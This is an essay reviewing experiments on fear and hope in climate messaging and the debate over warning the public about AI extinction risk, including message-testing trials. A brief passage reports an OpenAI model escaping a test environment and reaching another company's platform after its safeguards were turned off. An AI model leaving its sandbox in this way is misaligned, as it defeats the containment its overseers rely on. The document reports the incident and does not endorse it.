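Critics of frightening messages often relied on *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), a paper cited more than 1,200 times. It reports two studies of how people respond to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention, but fear generally did not make people feel personally engaged.

A warning can affect more than personal engagement. Someone who sees a picture of a flooded city may feel that the problem is far too big for them and still vote for a carbon tax. The studies are therefore better evidence about which images engage people than about whether alarming coverage weakens support for climate policy.

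Many people believe that the world is just and that people generally get what they deserve. A disaster that will hurt innocent children conflicts with this belief, and *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) proposed that some people resolve the conflict by deciding that the disaster is not real.

In the first experiment, researchers measured how strongly people believed in a just world and then gave them a news article about global warming. Every article opened with the same facts from the United Nations climate panel. Half ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions, such as new technology for reducing carbon emissions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Among people with a strong belief in a just world, the apocalyptic ending increased scepticism and the hopeful ending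 reduced it. People with a weak belief did not show this pattern.

The second experiment was designed to strengthen or weaken people's belief in a just world before they answered questions about climate change. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that 45 people unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or "Often, justice will not prevail". That is about 22 people per group, fewer than in the Greenwich dental experiment of 1953.

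Feinberg and Willer later came to think that the result needed checking. In a replication study, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) described the original experiments as underpowered (too small to detect an effect reliably) and noted that American opinion on climate change had since shifted. The first of the original experiments is also limited as evidence about fear, because its two endings differed both in how alarming they were and in whether they offered a solution. The result could equally support Witte's view that a threat needs to come with a remedy.

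Hopeful messages can also fail. In *A Cautionary Note About Messages of Hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that people told about progress in reducing carbon emissions saw less risk, felt less distress and were less motivated to reduce emissions further.

This seems to conflict with the megastudy by Goldwert and colleagues, where a hopeful message about the Sunrise Movement increased advocacy more than a frightening one did. But the two hopeful messages gave people different reasons for hope. Readers who learn that emissions are already falling may conclude that the problem is taking care of itself, which lowers perceived threat. The news that young activists helped to pass a law raises collective efficacy instead, because it is evidence that joining them could work.

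In *Reassessing Emotion in Climate Change Communication* (2017), Daniel Chapman, Brian Lickel and Ezra Markowitz argued against general rules of this sort. They objected to the assumption that fear and hope each produce a fixed response, arguing that an emotion's effect depends on who feels it, what they already believe and what happens next. The conflicting results of published studies gave them good reason for caution. Joshua Ettinger, an Oxford researcher quoted in Lethal Heating (2021), said of hope versus fear, "It's really cut down the middle." The studies had used different messages, audiences and outcomes, so nobody could tell which difference explained the conflict.

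### A test of 11 messages in 63 countries

A much larger experiment removed most of those differences. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured the same outcomes for everyone. With the help of outside experts, the team had selected and revised the 11 from 36 proposed by researchers around the world. The control group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

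The team measured four outcomes:

- belief, from 0 to 100, in statements such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity"
- support, from 0 to 100, for nine policies, including taxes on fossil fuels, airlines and meat, and more spending on public transport
- willingness to share a post on social media about how eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions
- effort on a dull task, in which people searched pages of 60 numbers for particular combinations, and the team paid for one real tree for each page they finished, up to eight

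One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message. Its wording closely follows the opening of "The Uninhabitable Earth", including the warning that people who worry mainly about rising seas are "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The experiment therefore comes close to directly testing the article that Mann and Wallace-Wells had argued about. Participants in this group also rated their emotions before and after reading.

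| Approach | What participants read or did | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Doom and gloom | Read about catastrophic consequences, with pictures | Largest rise in sharing (12.1%); fewer trees |
| Psychological distance | Read about recent disasters in their region and wrote about effects on their community | Largest rise in belief (2.3%); fewer trees |
| Letter to the future | Wrote to a child who would read the letter in about 2055 | Largest rise in policy support (2.6%); fewer trees |
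| Working together | Read a flyer inviting them to join their fellow citizens | Fewer trees; less sharing among the firmest sceptics |
| Collective action | Read about past successes, such as repairing the ozone layer | More policy support; more belief, even among sceptics |
| Future self | Wrote to themselves from the year 2030 | More policy support; more belief, even among sceptics |
| Scientific consensus | Read that 99% of climate scientists agree | More trees after adjusting for time |
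| National loyalty | Read a patriotic appeal, with the national flag | More trees after adjusting for time |
| Way of life | Read that climate change threatens their country's way of life | More trees after adjusting for time |
| Changing norms | Read that more and more people are taking action | More trees after adjusting for time |
| Others' concern | Learned how many people in their country or region see a climate emergency | No change in belief, policy support or sharing; more trees after adjusting for time |

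Most of the effects were small. Even the best approach raised belief by only 2.3 points out of 100, partly because average belief was already about 86. Policy support averaged about 72, and many people were already near the top of both scales, which left little room for any message to raise their scores.

None of the 11, including the doom message, reduced average belief or policy support. This counts against the claim that frightening articles typically lead people to doubt or dismiss climate change. But other approaches did better than the doom message on both outcomes, so the results give campaigners little reason to prefer it if they want to change minds or win support for a law.

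The doom message raised willingness to share the post by 12.1%, more than anything else tested, with a 94% probability that the true figure lies between 9.8% and 14.6%. Willingness also rose among people who mostly did not believe in climate change. But people who had read the doom message did less work on the tree task than the control group.

### Why the same message succeeded and failed

Sharing a post took a few seconds, while each page of the tree task required checking 60 numbers. A message can make people feel strongly enough to share a post without making them willing to do tedious work. Leventhal's tetanus experiments found a similar gap between intentions and action.

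The content of the post may also have mattered, because it described cutting out meat and dairy at two meals a day as "an easy way to fight" climate change. People who had just read about catastrophe could pass on a simple remedy, much as readers of the earthquake article could buy a kit. The result does not show that they would have shared the frightening text itself.

Their willingness to share also counts against one prediction of Witte's model. People in fear control try to avoid the subject. If the doom message had put most of its readers into that state, fewer should have offered to post about climate change to their friends.

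The fall in tree planting is harder to interpret. The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and participants had signed up for a study of about 15 minutes. Someone who has spent five minutes reading or writing has less patience left for a voluntary task at the end. When the team adjusted for time, five other approaches increased tree planting, but the doom message did not, and some of the negative effects remained.

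Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest learned helplessness as another explanation. A message that makes the danger seem enormous may make planting a few trees seem pointless, which is the paralysis that Mann feared. But the patriotic and scientific consensus messages were much shorter and less demanding than the doom message, and a statistical adjustment cannot fully separate length from content. An experiment with a calm text as long as the doom message would be a better test.

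The team considered whether people who had shared the post felt they had done their part and so skipped the tree-planting task. The data do not support this, since in every group people who were willing to share planted more trees than those who were not. Half of all participants completed all eight pages, which means that many were willing to do the work regardless of what they had read.

In a linked study, behavioural scientists predicted how the approaches would affect Americans. They were more accurate than the public on belief and policy support, but neither group could predict the effect on tree planting. A campaigner's confidence that doom motivates or paralyses people is therefore poor evidence of how people will act.

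### The boomerang among sceptics

Among people with low or moderate belief in climate change (0 to about 65 on the 100-point scale), the doom message appeared to reduce support for climate policies, an important result that did not show in the averages. This is a true boomerang effect, because the comparison was with people who had read Dickens instead of a climate message. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found no such effect in any of their categories of fear appeal, most of which were about health.

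Writing a letter to a future child, by contrast, increased policy support at nearly every level of belief. So sceptics could be persuaded, and something about the doom message seems to have put them off. They may have found it exaggerated. The attempt to frighten them may also have made them more resentful of the policies, several of which were taxes. Such resentment would fit reactance theory and explain why the same people became more willing to share a dietary tip, which forces nothing on anyone. But the study was not designed to test whether people felt pressured.

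The sceptic result also calls for some caution because the team did not ask people about their beliefs before they read the messages. Instead, it estimated each person's earlier belief by subtracting the message's estimated effect from the answers they gave afterwards. These effects were small, so the estimates are probably close, but a study that measured belief beforehand would give stronger evidence.

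### How to measure climate fatalism

Climate fatalists, who accept the danger but think nothing can be done, are far fewer than pessimists, who doubt that people will do enough. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, well under a fifth of Americans have agreed that it is already too late to do anything about global warming.

Jennifer Marlon and colleagues showed why the difference matters in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019). They asked Americans what made them hopeful or doubtful, and related the answers to support for climate policy and willingness to take political action. They distinguished four attitudes:

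| Attitude | Typical belief | Link with policy support and political action |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | People are starting to act and can solve this | Positive |
| Constructive doubt | People may not do enough | Positive |
| False hope | God or nature will take care of it | Negative |
| Fatalistic doubt | Humans cannot affect the climate | Negative |

A single question about hope would combine the first attitude with the third, and the answers might show no relationship with action. Similarly, someone can be a committed campaigner because they doubt that governments will act. Surveys that count every gloomy answer as fatalism will therefore exaggerate how many people have given up. These correlations cannot show that constructive doubt makes people act, since people who campaign on climate change also see more of the obstacles.

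The phrase "too late" causes a similar problem. It may be too late to keep warming below a particular limit but still possible to prevent a lot of further harm. A respondent who knows this could answer yes to "Is it too late to stop climate change?" and no to "Is it too late to reduce the damage?", but only someone who answers yes to both is a fatalist.

Changes over time can mislead too. Suppose 60% of a country accepts climate change in one survey and 80% in the next, and in both surveys a tenth of those who accept it think it is too late to act. The fatalists have grown from 6% of the population to 8%, a rise of a third, although people who accept climate change are no more fatalistic than before. Former sceptics have started to accept the problem, and most of them think something can be done, but a pollster might report the rise as spreading despair.

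Even a real rise in fatalism would not show that alarming articles had caused it, because people also see emissions continue, governments miss their targets and heatwaves get worse. To isolate the effect of a message, researchers have to randomly assign who sees it and then ask participants how likely they think success in limiting climate change is.

### Letters from the future

In a trial reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) recruited American parents with a child aged 15 or under. All of them read about two versions of the year 2050, one where the public had rejected strong climate policies and one where it had supported them. One group read a neutral report. Another read letters that a language model had written in the voice of an unnamed person living in 2050. For the third group, the letters were in the voice of the parent's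 own child as an adult and used the child's name, age, gender and home town.

The team then asked about a package of policies, including heavy taxes on coal and oil, and gave each parent a 50-cent bonus to keep or donate to a tree-planting charity. The main analysis covered 1,654 parents.

| Outcome, compared with the report | Letter from a future person (95% interval) | Letter from own child (95% interval) |
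|---|---|---|
| Support for the policy package (1 to 7) | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14) |
| Donated the bonus | +3 points (−2 to 9) | +4 points (−2 to 10) |
| Empathy with people in 2050 | +0.63 (0.47 to 0.79) | +0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) |
| Perceived likelihood of the good future (1 to 7) | −0.42 (−0.62 to −0.21) | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.09) |

The letters made parents care more about people in 2050 but did not detectably change their policy support or their donations. Hearing from their own child made no more difference than hearing from a stranger. Parents who read either letter also thought the good future was less likely than parents who read the report did.

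This is a small shift towards fatalism, even though every letter writer described a good future as well as a bad one. So adding a hopeful passage to a vivid warning does not necessarily protect people's belief that success is possible. The team suggests that contrasting the two futures may have made the good one seem less achievable. But the report also described both, so the contrast alone cannot explain the difference. Vivid detail may have made the good future sound implausibly good.

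Parents who thought the good future less likely had not necessarily given up. The fall was only 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, and the letters did not reliably make the bad future seem more likely. In the study's statistical model, each additional point of perceived likelihood for the good future was associated with 0.25 points more policy support. The fall would therefore reduce support by only about 0.1 points, too little for a study of this size to detect.

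The trial is also limited as evidence about fear, because the letters did not make parents more afraid than the report did. Across all three groups, more fearful parents supported the policies more, by about a quarter of a point for each point of fear. That fits the survey by Hanss and colleagues, where people who were more distressed about climate change believed more strongly that they could help, but neither result shows that the fear or distress came first.

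Another weakness of the main analysis is that it excluded everyone who had not opened both futures. This was planned from the start, but it affected the groups unequally. It left 659 people in the report group, 515 in the stranger's letter group and 480 in the child's letter group. If the groups began at equal size, about 82% of the report readers stayed in the analysis, compared with 64% and 59% of the letter readers. The letter readers who remained may have been more patient or more interested in the climate, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

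The trial gives some support to the idea that vivid climate messages can make success seem less likely, but none to the idea that they turn large numbers of people into fatalists. Wallace-Wells was probably right that complacency was the more common problem in 2017, though this does not mean that his article was a good way to reduce it.

### Which results depend on politics

In the United States, accepting a climate warning often means siding with a political party, which is seldom true of health warnings. Dan Kahan, a Yale professor who studies how the public judges risk, told Science News that most people do not form their opinions from the news they read. "They get the memo from their communities," he said. His account fits the boomerang effect that Hart and Nisbet found among Republicans who read about distant victims, and Goldwert and colleagues' finding that most climate messages had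 little effect on Republicans.

The boomerang among sceptics in the 63-country study may have a similar cause, but disbelief is not the same as party loyalty. Average belief was high in every country and varied little between them, including places where climate change is not a major party issue. Researchers could test whether politics is responsible by comparing sceptics in countries where the parties disagree about climate change with sceptics in countries where they do not. If only the first group reacted against the doom message, alarming language would be less likely to backfire in campaigns about less partisan dangers.

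The gap between sharing and effort depends less on politics. Tree planting fell at every level of belief in climate change, and sharing rose among both believers and sceptics. Any warning about a large and distant danger could plausibly increase discussion without increasing effort.

The nearest climate equivalent to the personal remedy in a health warning is reducing one's carbon footprint, and governments and charities often promote calculators to help people do this. Sinclair and colleagues found that telling people their footprint did not change how they behaved.

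## How people who discuss AI risk disagree about warning the public

People who think AI could cause human extinction disagree about how to tell the public. Some want to say so outright, some would start with smaller harms that people already feel, and others think offering a remedy matters most. Some critics think nobody should warn of extinction at all.

### What the warnings say

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They did not say in the statement how AI might kill everyone, how likely this was or what governments should do. DW's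 *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went much further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, an AI smarter than humans at everything, everyone on Earth will die. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's website, says "We do not mean that as hyperbole" and calls for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence. The claim is conditional, but a listener who misses the "if" may think it means everyone will die whatever people do.

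### Saying plainly that extinction is possible

The main argument for plain speaking is that milder warnings cannot justify the measures needed. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would be an absurd response to deepfakes, so people who have heard only about deepfakes have no reason to support one.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares adds that people are good at spotting dishonesty. Speakers who argue about problems they privately consider secondary tend to sound slightly off, and listeners conclude that they are confused or hiding something. Soares also thinks speakers don't need to avoid mentioning extinction. At one dinner, guests worried about AI brought up AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of a superintelligence that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years. There may also be too little time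 to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to the risk of extinction.

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay published before the book, Soares discusses SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be more explicit about extinction and propose tougher rules. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter thought a milder version might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt to protect established companies from competitors, because people who really feared extinction would hardly ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

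In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI says he thinks most lawmakers have never heard of the extinction risk from AI, and that persuading them is the easiest step once they have. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. One reader objected that only about 35 of the 112 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The reader looked up five of the signatories and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence.

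The signatures are good evidence against the prediction that politicians would refuse to listen. They don't show that plain warnings work better than mild ones, because ControlAI did not give a comparable group of lawmakers a milder briefing.

Soares asks people to be courageous in what they say, and accepts that an arrogant tone can provoke a backlash. A speaker could therefore follow this advice and avoid the controlling language that provokes reactance by saying that AI could kill everyone, but not telling listeners what they must do about it.

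### Leading with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues take the extinction risk seriously but doubt that it can mobilise the public. They argue that most people favour regulating AI but rank it below war, climate change and unemployment, and that lobbyists have more influence on issues voters care little about. They therefore think campaigners should begin with what already worries people. In surveys in the United States and four European countries in June 2025, 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Extinction did worst of the six themes in the team's own message test.

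One team hopes that rules adopted for familiar harms will also protect against catastrophe. Legislators alarmed by teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which could later apply to more dangerous systems. The team compares this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security came to be grouped as "the environment". It acknowledges that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots.

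Some campaigners who worry mainly about extinction have come to a similar view. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement with so many causes would eventually drop extinction as one of them.

Soares also objects that the remedies for deepfakes or bioterrorism are quite different from those for superintelligence. How much this matters depends on the rule. An age limit would do nothing to stop a company from building a superintelligence. Compulsory testing might stop one, but only if it happened during development, because a system could already be dangerous in the laboratory before a pre-release test.

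### Whether psychology rules out extinction warnings

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people reject warnings of extinction. They say they inferred these from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

One reason the team gives is that people avoid reminders of their own death. This relies on terror management theory, whose best-known prediction failed in the Many Labs 4 replication. Even if the theory is right and such warnings harden existing views, they could make people who already distrust technology companies more eager to restrain them. The argument also fits poorly with other evidence in the paper. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which is hard to reconcile with widespread denial. The stories that most increased public interest in regulation were about young people's deaths,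 though the theory concerns reminders of one's own death.

Another reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, but a person who expects the first year's increase to repeat will predict that it is only 11 times as large. Psychologists have found this error even in highly educated people, and it could make a story about rapidly self-improving AI seem unrealistic. However, the same error should also lead people to underestimate future job losses, so it is a poor reason to talk about jobs instead. Campaigners can also tell the audience when experts think dangerous systems might arrive, so that people don't have to work it out themselves.

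The remaining reason is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues infer from this that a danger unlike anything people have lived through will fail to engage them. But the effect concerns memory, and people can remember a warning without supporting a law or joining a protest.

Research on persuasion gives this idea better support. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing the audience's own susceptibility improved intentions and behaviour. *Climate Change From a Distance* cites several studies in which people who saw climate change as more distant were less concerned about it. Yet *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, finds little evidence in earlier research that making climate change feel closer is enough to make people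 act. Much of the supporting evidence is correlational, and people may see a problem as close because they already care about it.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with two dangers that most people have never experienced. Some participants used an AI system to write a story about their own lives, set either during a cyberattack on satellites or after cuts to medical training had delayed a specialist's appointment by 14 months. Others read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

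| Effect of writing about one's own life, in standard deviations | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How close the danger felt, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Both experiments made the danger feel closer by almost the same amount, but the satellite experiment changed policy attitudes much more. Part of that difference may come from measurement, because the satellite experiment included more policy questions. The effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject.

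So campaigners can make an unprecedented danger feel personal, though this doesn't reliably win support for a policy. That weakens the case for talking about jobs instead. A warning of extinction can also be personal. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* recommends telling people that "humanity" means their friends, their family and themselves. This may add little, since in the climate trial by Powdthavee and colleagues, letters from a parent's own child worked no better than letters from a stranger.

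### Pairing the danger with a remedy

Other writers accept that the public should hear about the risk of extinction but worry about how people will respond. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, compares learning about the risk to receiving a cancer diagnosis, when people learn that they will die early and feel they can do nothing about it. It therefore suggests things an ordinary person can do, such as writing a letter, going to a protest or giving money. This is close to Witte's advice about fear appeals, except that the remedies are collective rather than personal.

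*Defeatism as disempowerment*, a 2026 essay, responds to a commenter who compared humanity facing AI to Native Americans facing European settlers. The essayist agrees that the dangers are serious but calls the analogy misleading, because Native Americans had no say in what the settlers intended, whereas people are building AI and can change course. The essayist argues that if the public feels the outcome is settled, pressure on governments will weaken and the pessimists will help bring about what they fear. In a discussion of *A request to keep pessimistic AI posts actionable*, another writer likens despair to an animal playing dead.

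A proposed remedy helps only if people believe in it. A treaty would need rival governments to agree, and Transformer calls one "relatively unattainable" at present. Supporters point out that countries have given up very large nuclear warheads and some of the most dangerous biological weapons. *Best practices already exist* attributes much of the hopelessness to learned helplessness and mentions one ControlAI campaigner who persuaded Canadian MPs from several parties to speak up. Describing such small successes may do more for collective efficacy than proposing a treaty, since the climate megastudy's most effective message described something activists had already achieved.

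Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a remedy, so they differ from these writers mainly in emphasis. Their march is a collective remedy in which people pledge to go to Washington only if 100,000 people make the same pledge, so nobody risks joining a march too small to matter.

### Dropping talk of extinction

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the warnings are poorly founded and harmful. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) discusses an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has at least a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. He accepts that the researcher is sincere but says the number "seems plucked out of thin air". He thinks lawmakers should deal urgently with fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse images, and that talk of extinction obscures these harms. Others, including Serazio (2026) in *AI might “kill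 us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, suspect that the warnings also advertise the technology's power.

Ball also argues that these stories hide who is responsible. When an OpenAI model got out of a test environment and reached another company's platform, many reports said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Whom people hold responsible seems to matter, since in the nuclear debate the activists of the 1980s, unlike the survivalists, blamed governments for the danger. But people who warn of extinction can also blame companies, as Soares does when describing them as racing to build superintelligence.

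In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the danger a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else, and objects that journalists assume the people who build the technology must know best. The objection is a fair criticism of how reporters treat a single estimate, but it does not show that the danger is negligible. That would require an argument about what advanced AI systems could do and whether people could control them.

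An experiment can test the claim that warnings of extinction from AI distract from present harms, by measuring whether people who read about extinction become less concerned about those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports that they do not. The claim that the warnings are unfounded needs different evidence, because no survey of the public can settle whether AI could cause extinction.

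### What each position predicts

The writers do not all address every outcome, so some of these predictions extend their arguments.

| Outcome | Say it plainly | Lead with jobs and children | Add a remedy | Drop extinction talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the extinction risk | Rises once people hear the case | Hardly changes, because people dismiss it | Rises, but people may suppress it if they see no remedy | Rises without good reason |
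| Policy support | Rises for a ban or treaty | Rises more after messages about jobs or children, then spreads to rules against catastrophe | Rises most when the remedy seems workable | Moves away from rules on present harms |
| Salience | Rises as more people hear | Rises only through familiar harms | Lasts only if people have something to do | Rises for extinction, falls for present harms |
| Fatalism | Stays low, because people want to live | People avoid the subject instead of acting | Rises if the warning offers no remedy | Rises if AI seems beyond human control |
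| Trust in the messenger | Higher than for someone who hides their view | Higher for someone who talks about people's own concerns | Falls if the messenger offers only doom | Insiders gain authority they haven't earned |

People who favor speaking plainly about extinction and people who favor leading with jobs disagree most sharply about policy support. Researchers could give one group a message about extinction and another a message about jobs, then ask both whether they support job protection and a treaty on superintelligence. If the jobs message raised support only for job protection, it would look doubtful that concern about jobs spills over into support for a treaty, although this might still happen later through politics. Researchers could also include a remedy in the extinction message for half of its readers, to test whether the remedy prevents fatalism.

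Soares's claim about dishonesty needs a different test. Participants could watch speakers who all fear extinction, some of whom say so while others discuss only deepfakes, and rate how much they trust each one. Researchers could then reveal that all the speakers fear extinction and ask for new ratings. If people detect concealment as easily as Soares believes, they should trust the evasive speakers less even before they learn this.

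### What someone who believes the danger is real owes the public

Whether a warning persuades people is a different question from whether a speaker ought to give it. Soares reports that critics accuse him of trying to avoid a "taboo tradeoff between honesty and effectiveness" by insisting that honesty is also the most effective approach. If experiments showed that it was not, campaigners would have to decide whether honesty or effectiveness mattered more to them.

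In replies to readers of *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour says that honesty is worthwhile in itself and that people who work on AI policy because they fear extinction should make that motive abundantly clear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason for the 2023 statement. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes him telling the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". On this view, people have a right to know about a threat to their own lives, whether or not the information moves them to act.

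An honest campaigner can still choose which risk to raise first. Sherman talks to parents about their children and says openly that his main concern is extinction. A campaigner who tells the same parents that chatbots are the main danger, while privately fearing extinction much more, deceives them. One reader suspected ControlAI of this sort of deception in its earlier campaign against deepfakes, thinking its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading.

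Honesty also rules out exaggeration. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) argues that people who repeat a warning that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade should keep the word "could". Someone who puts the risk at 10% would mislead people by telling them that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect that outcome, so they would mislead people by calling it a 10% risk. Those who offer a remedy must not make success sound more likely than they think it is, even to prevent despair.

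The same duty gives Ball reason to speak against the warnings, since he thinks they are unfounded. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the book, says the only question that matters is whether the book's claim is correct. That is the right test of whether to believe Yudkowsky and Soares, but a campaigner who already believes them still has to find out how people respond to the claim.

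## What experiments on AI warnings have found

Researchers have tested AI warnings on the public since 2023. Most asked whether people thought a catastrophe was more likely after hearing about it. Few measured what people then did, and fewer asked what people thought of whoever gave the warning.

### News headlines about extinction

The largest experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, as Philip Ball and others claim. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three of them in 2024, with 10,800 people in total, and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of The New York Times. One group read five items about catastrophic risks. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias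 and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 (could be chance) |
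| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Only one result, the fall of 0.42 points in May, suggests that they also distracted people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would pass the usual statistical test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the May result narrowly missed the threshold. The June experiment found no fall, and it was a better test because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement about immediate harms instead of one picked at random.

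This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation. It doesn't settle Ball's complaint about lawmakers. Survey respondents can rate both dangers highly, but lawmakers have limited time, so working on superintelligence leaves them less time for deepfakes.

The first question in the table, about how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, also combined two things. Someone could become more convinced that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting it to cause one.

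People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two, if they happened, as about equal. The similar impact ratings resemble the insensitivity to large numbers that Slovic describes, though people could hardly use a ten-point scale to show that they thought one harm was a thousand times worse than another.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked people about AI policy and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article reports only the ratings of risk.

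### Messages ranked against one another

Trippenbach and colleagues, who favour warnings that lead with jobs and children, tested which messages people find most compelling. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and recruited 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition.

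Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, it was the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

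Three messages are a small sample of a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real, lowered the score for the whole theme. A different extinction message might also have scored better, although the team found that the theme mattered more than the message's style.

A ranking of this kind shows how messages compare, but not whether any of them works. Suppose researchers somehow knew how each of four messages would change the share of people who sign a petition, in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing:

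| Message | Audience A | Audience B | Audience C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +12 | +5 | −1 |
| Children | +10 | +3 | −3 |
| Weapons | +6 | −1 | −7 |
| Extinction | +4 | −3 | −9 |

If people choose the message that moves them most, all three audiences will name the jobs message as the most compelling and the extinction message as the least. But the extinction message succeeds with audience A and boomerangs with audience B, and every message boomerangs with audience C. A message's score is usually the number of times people picked it as most compelling minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, so some messages must score below zero even if all of them work. The test by Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that read no message, so the extinction message's low score is not evidence that it boomeranged.

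People may also misjudge which messages would move them. *How climate movements can use social media*, from the London School of Economics, describes a study in which people said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better.

### A randomised trial in Britain

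A trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, avoids part of this problem because each person read about one kind of harm. In March 2026 the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

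The lab appears to have scaled the index so that the strongest harm scores 100, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. The essay doesn't explain what zero represents. If it is the willingness of people who read no warning, the extinction text had a small positive effect; otherwise, the text could have had no effect or a negative one.

More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. The lab's director had planned to compare the harms using actions such as signing a petition, according to *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for the research on Manifund. The essay gives only the overall share who signed, so it doesn't show whether people who had read about extinction signed less often.

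Extinction was a poor theme for recruiting campaigners in both the British trial and the American ranking. It is harder to compare which themes worked better, because the American test had no environmental messages. Jobs did best in that test, but in the British trial they scored little more than half as much as the environment.

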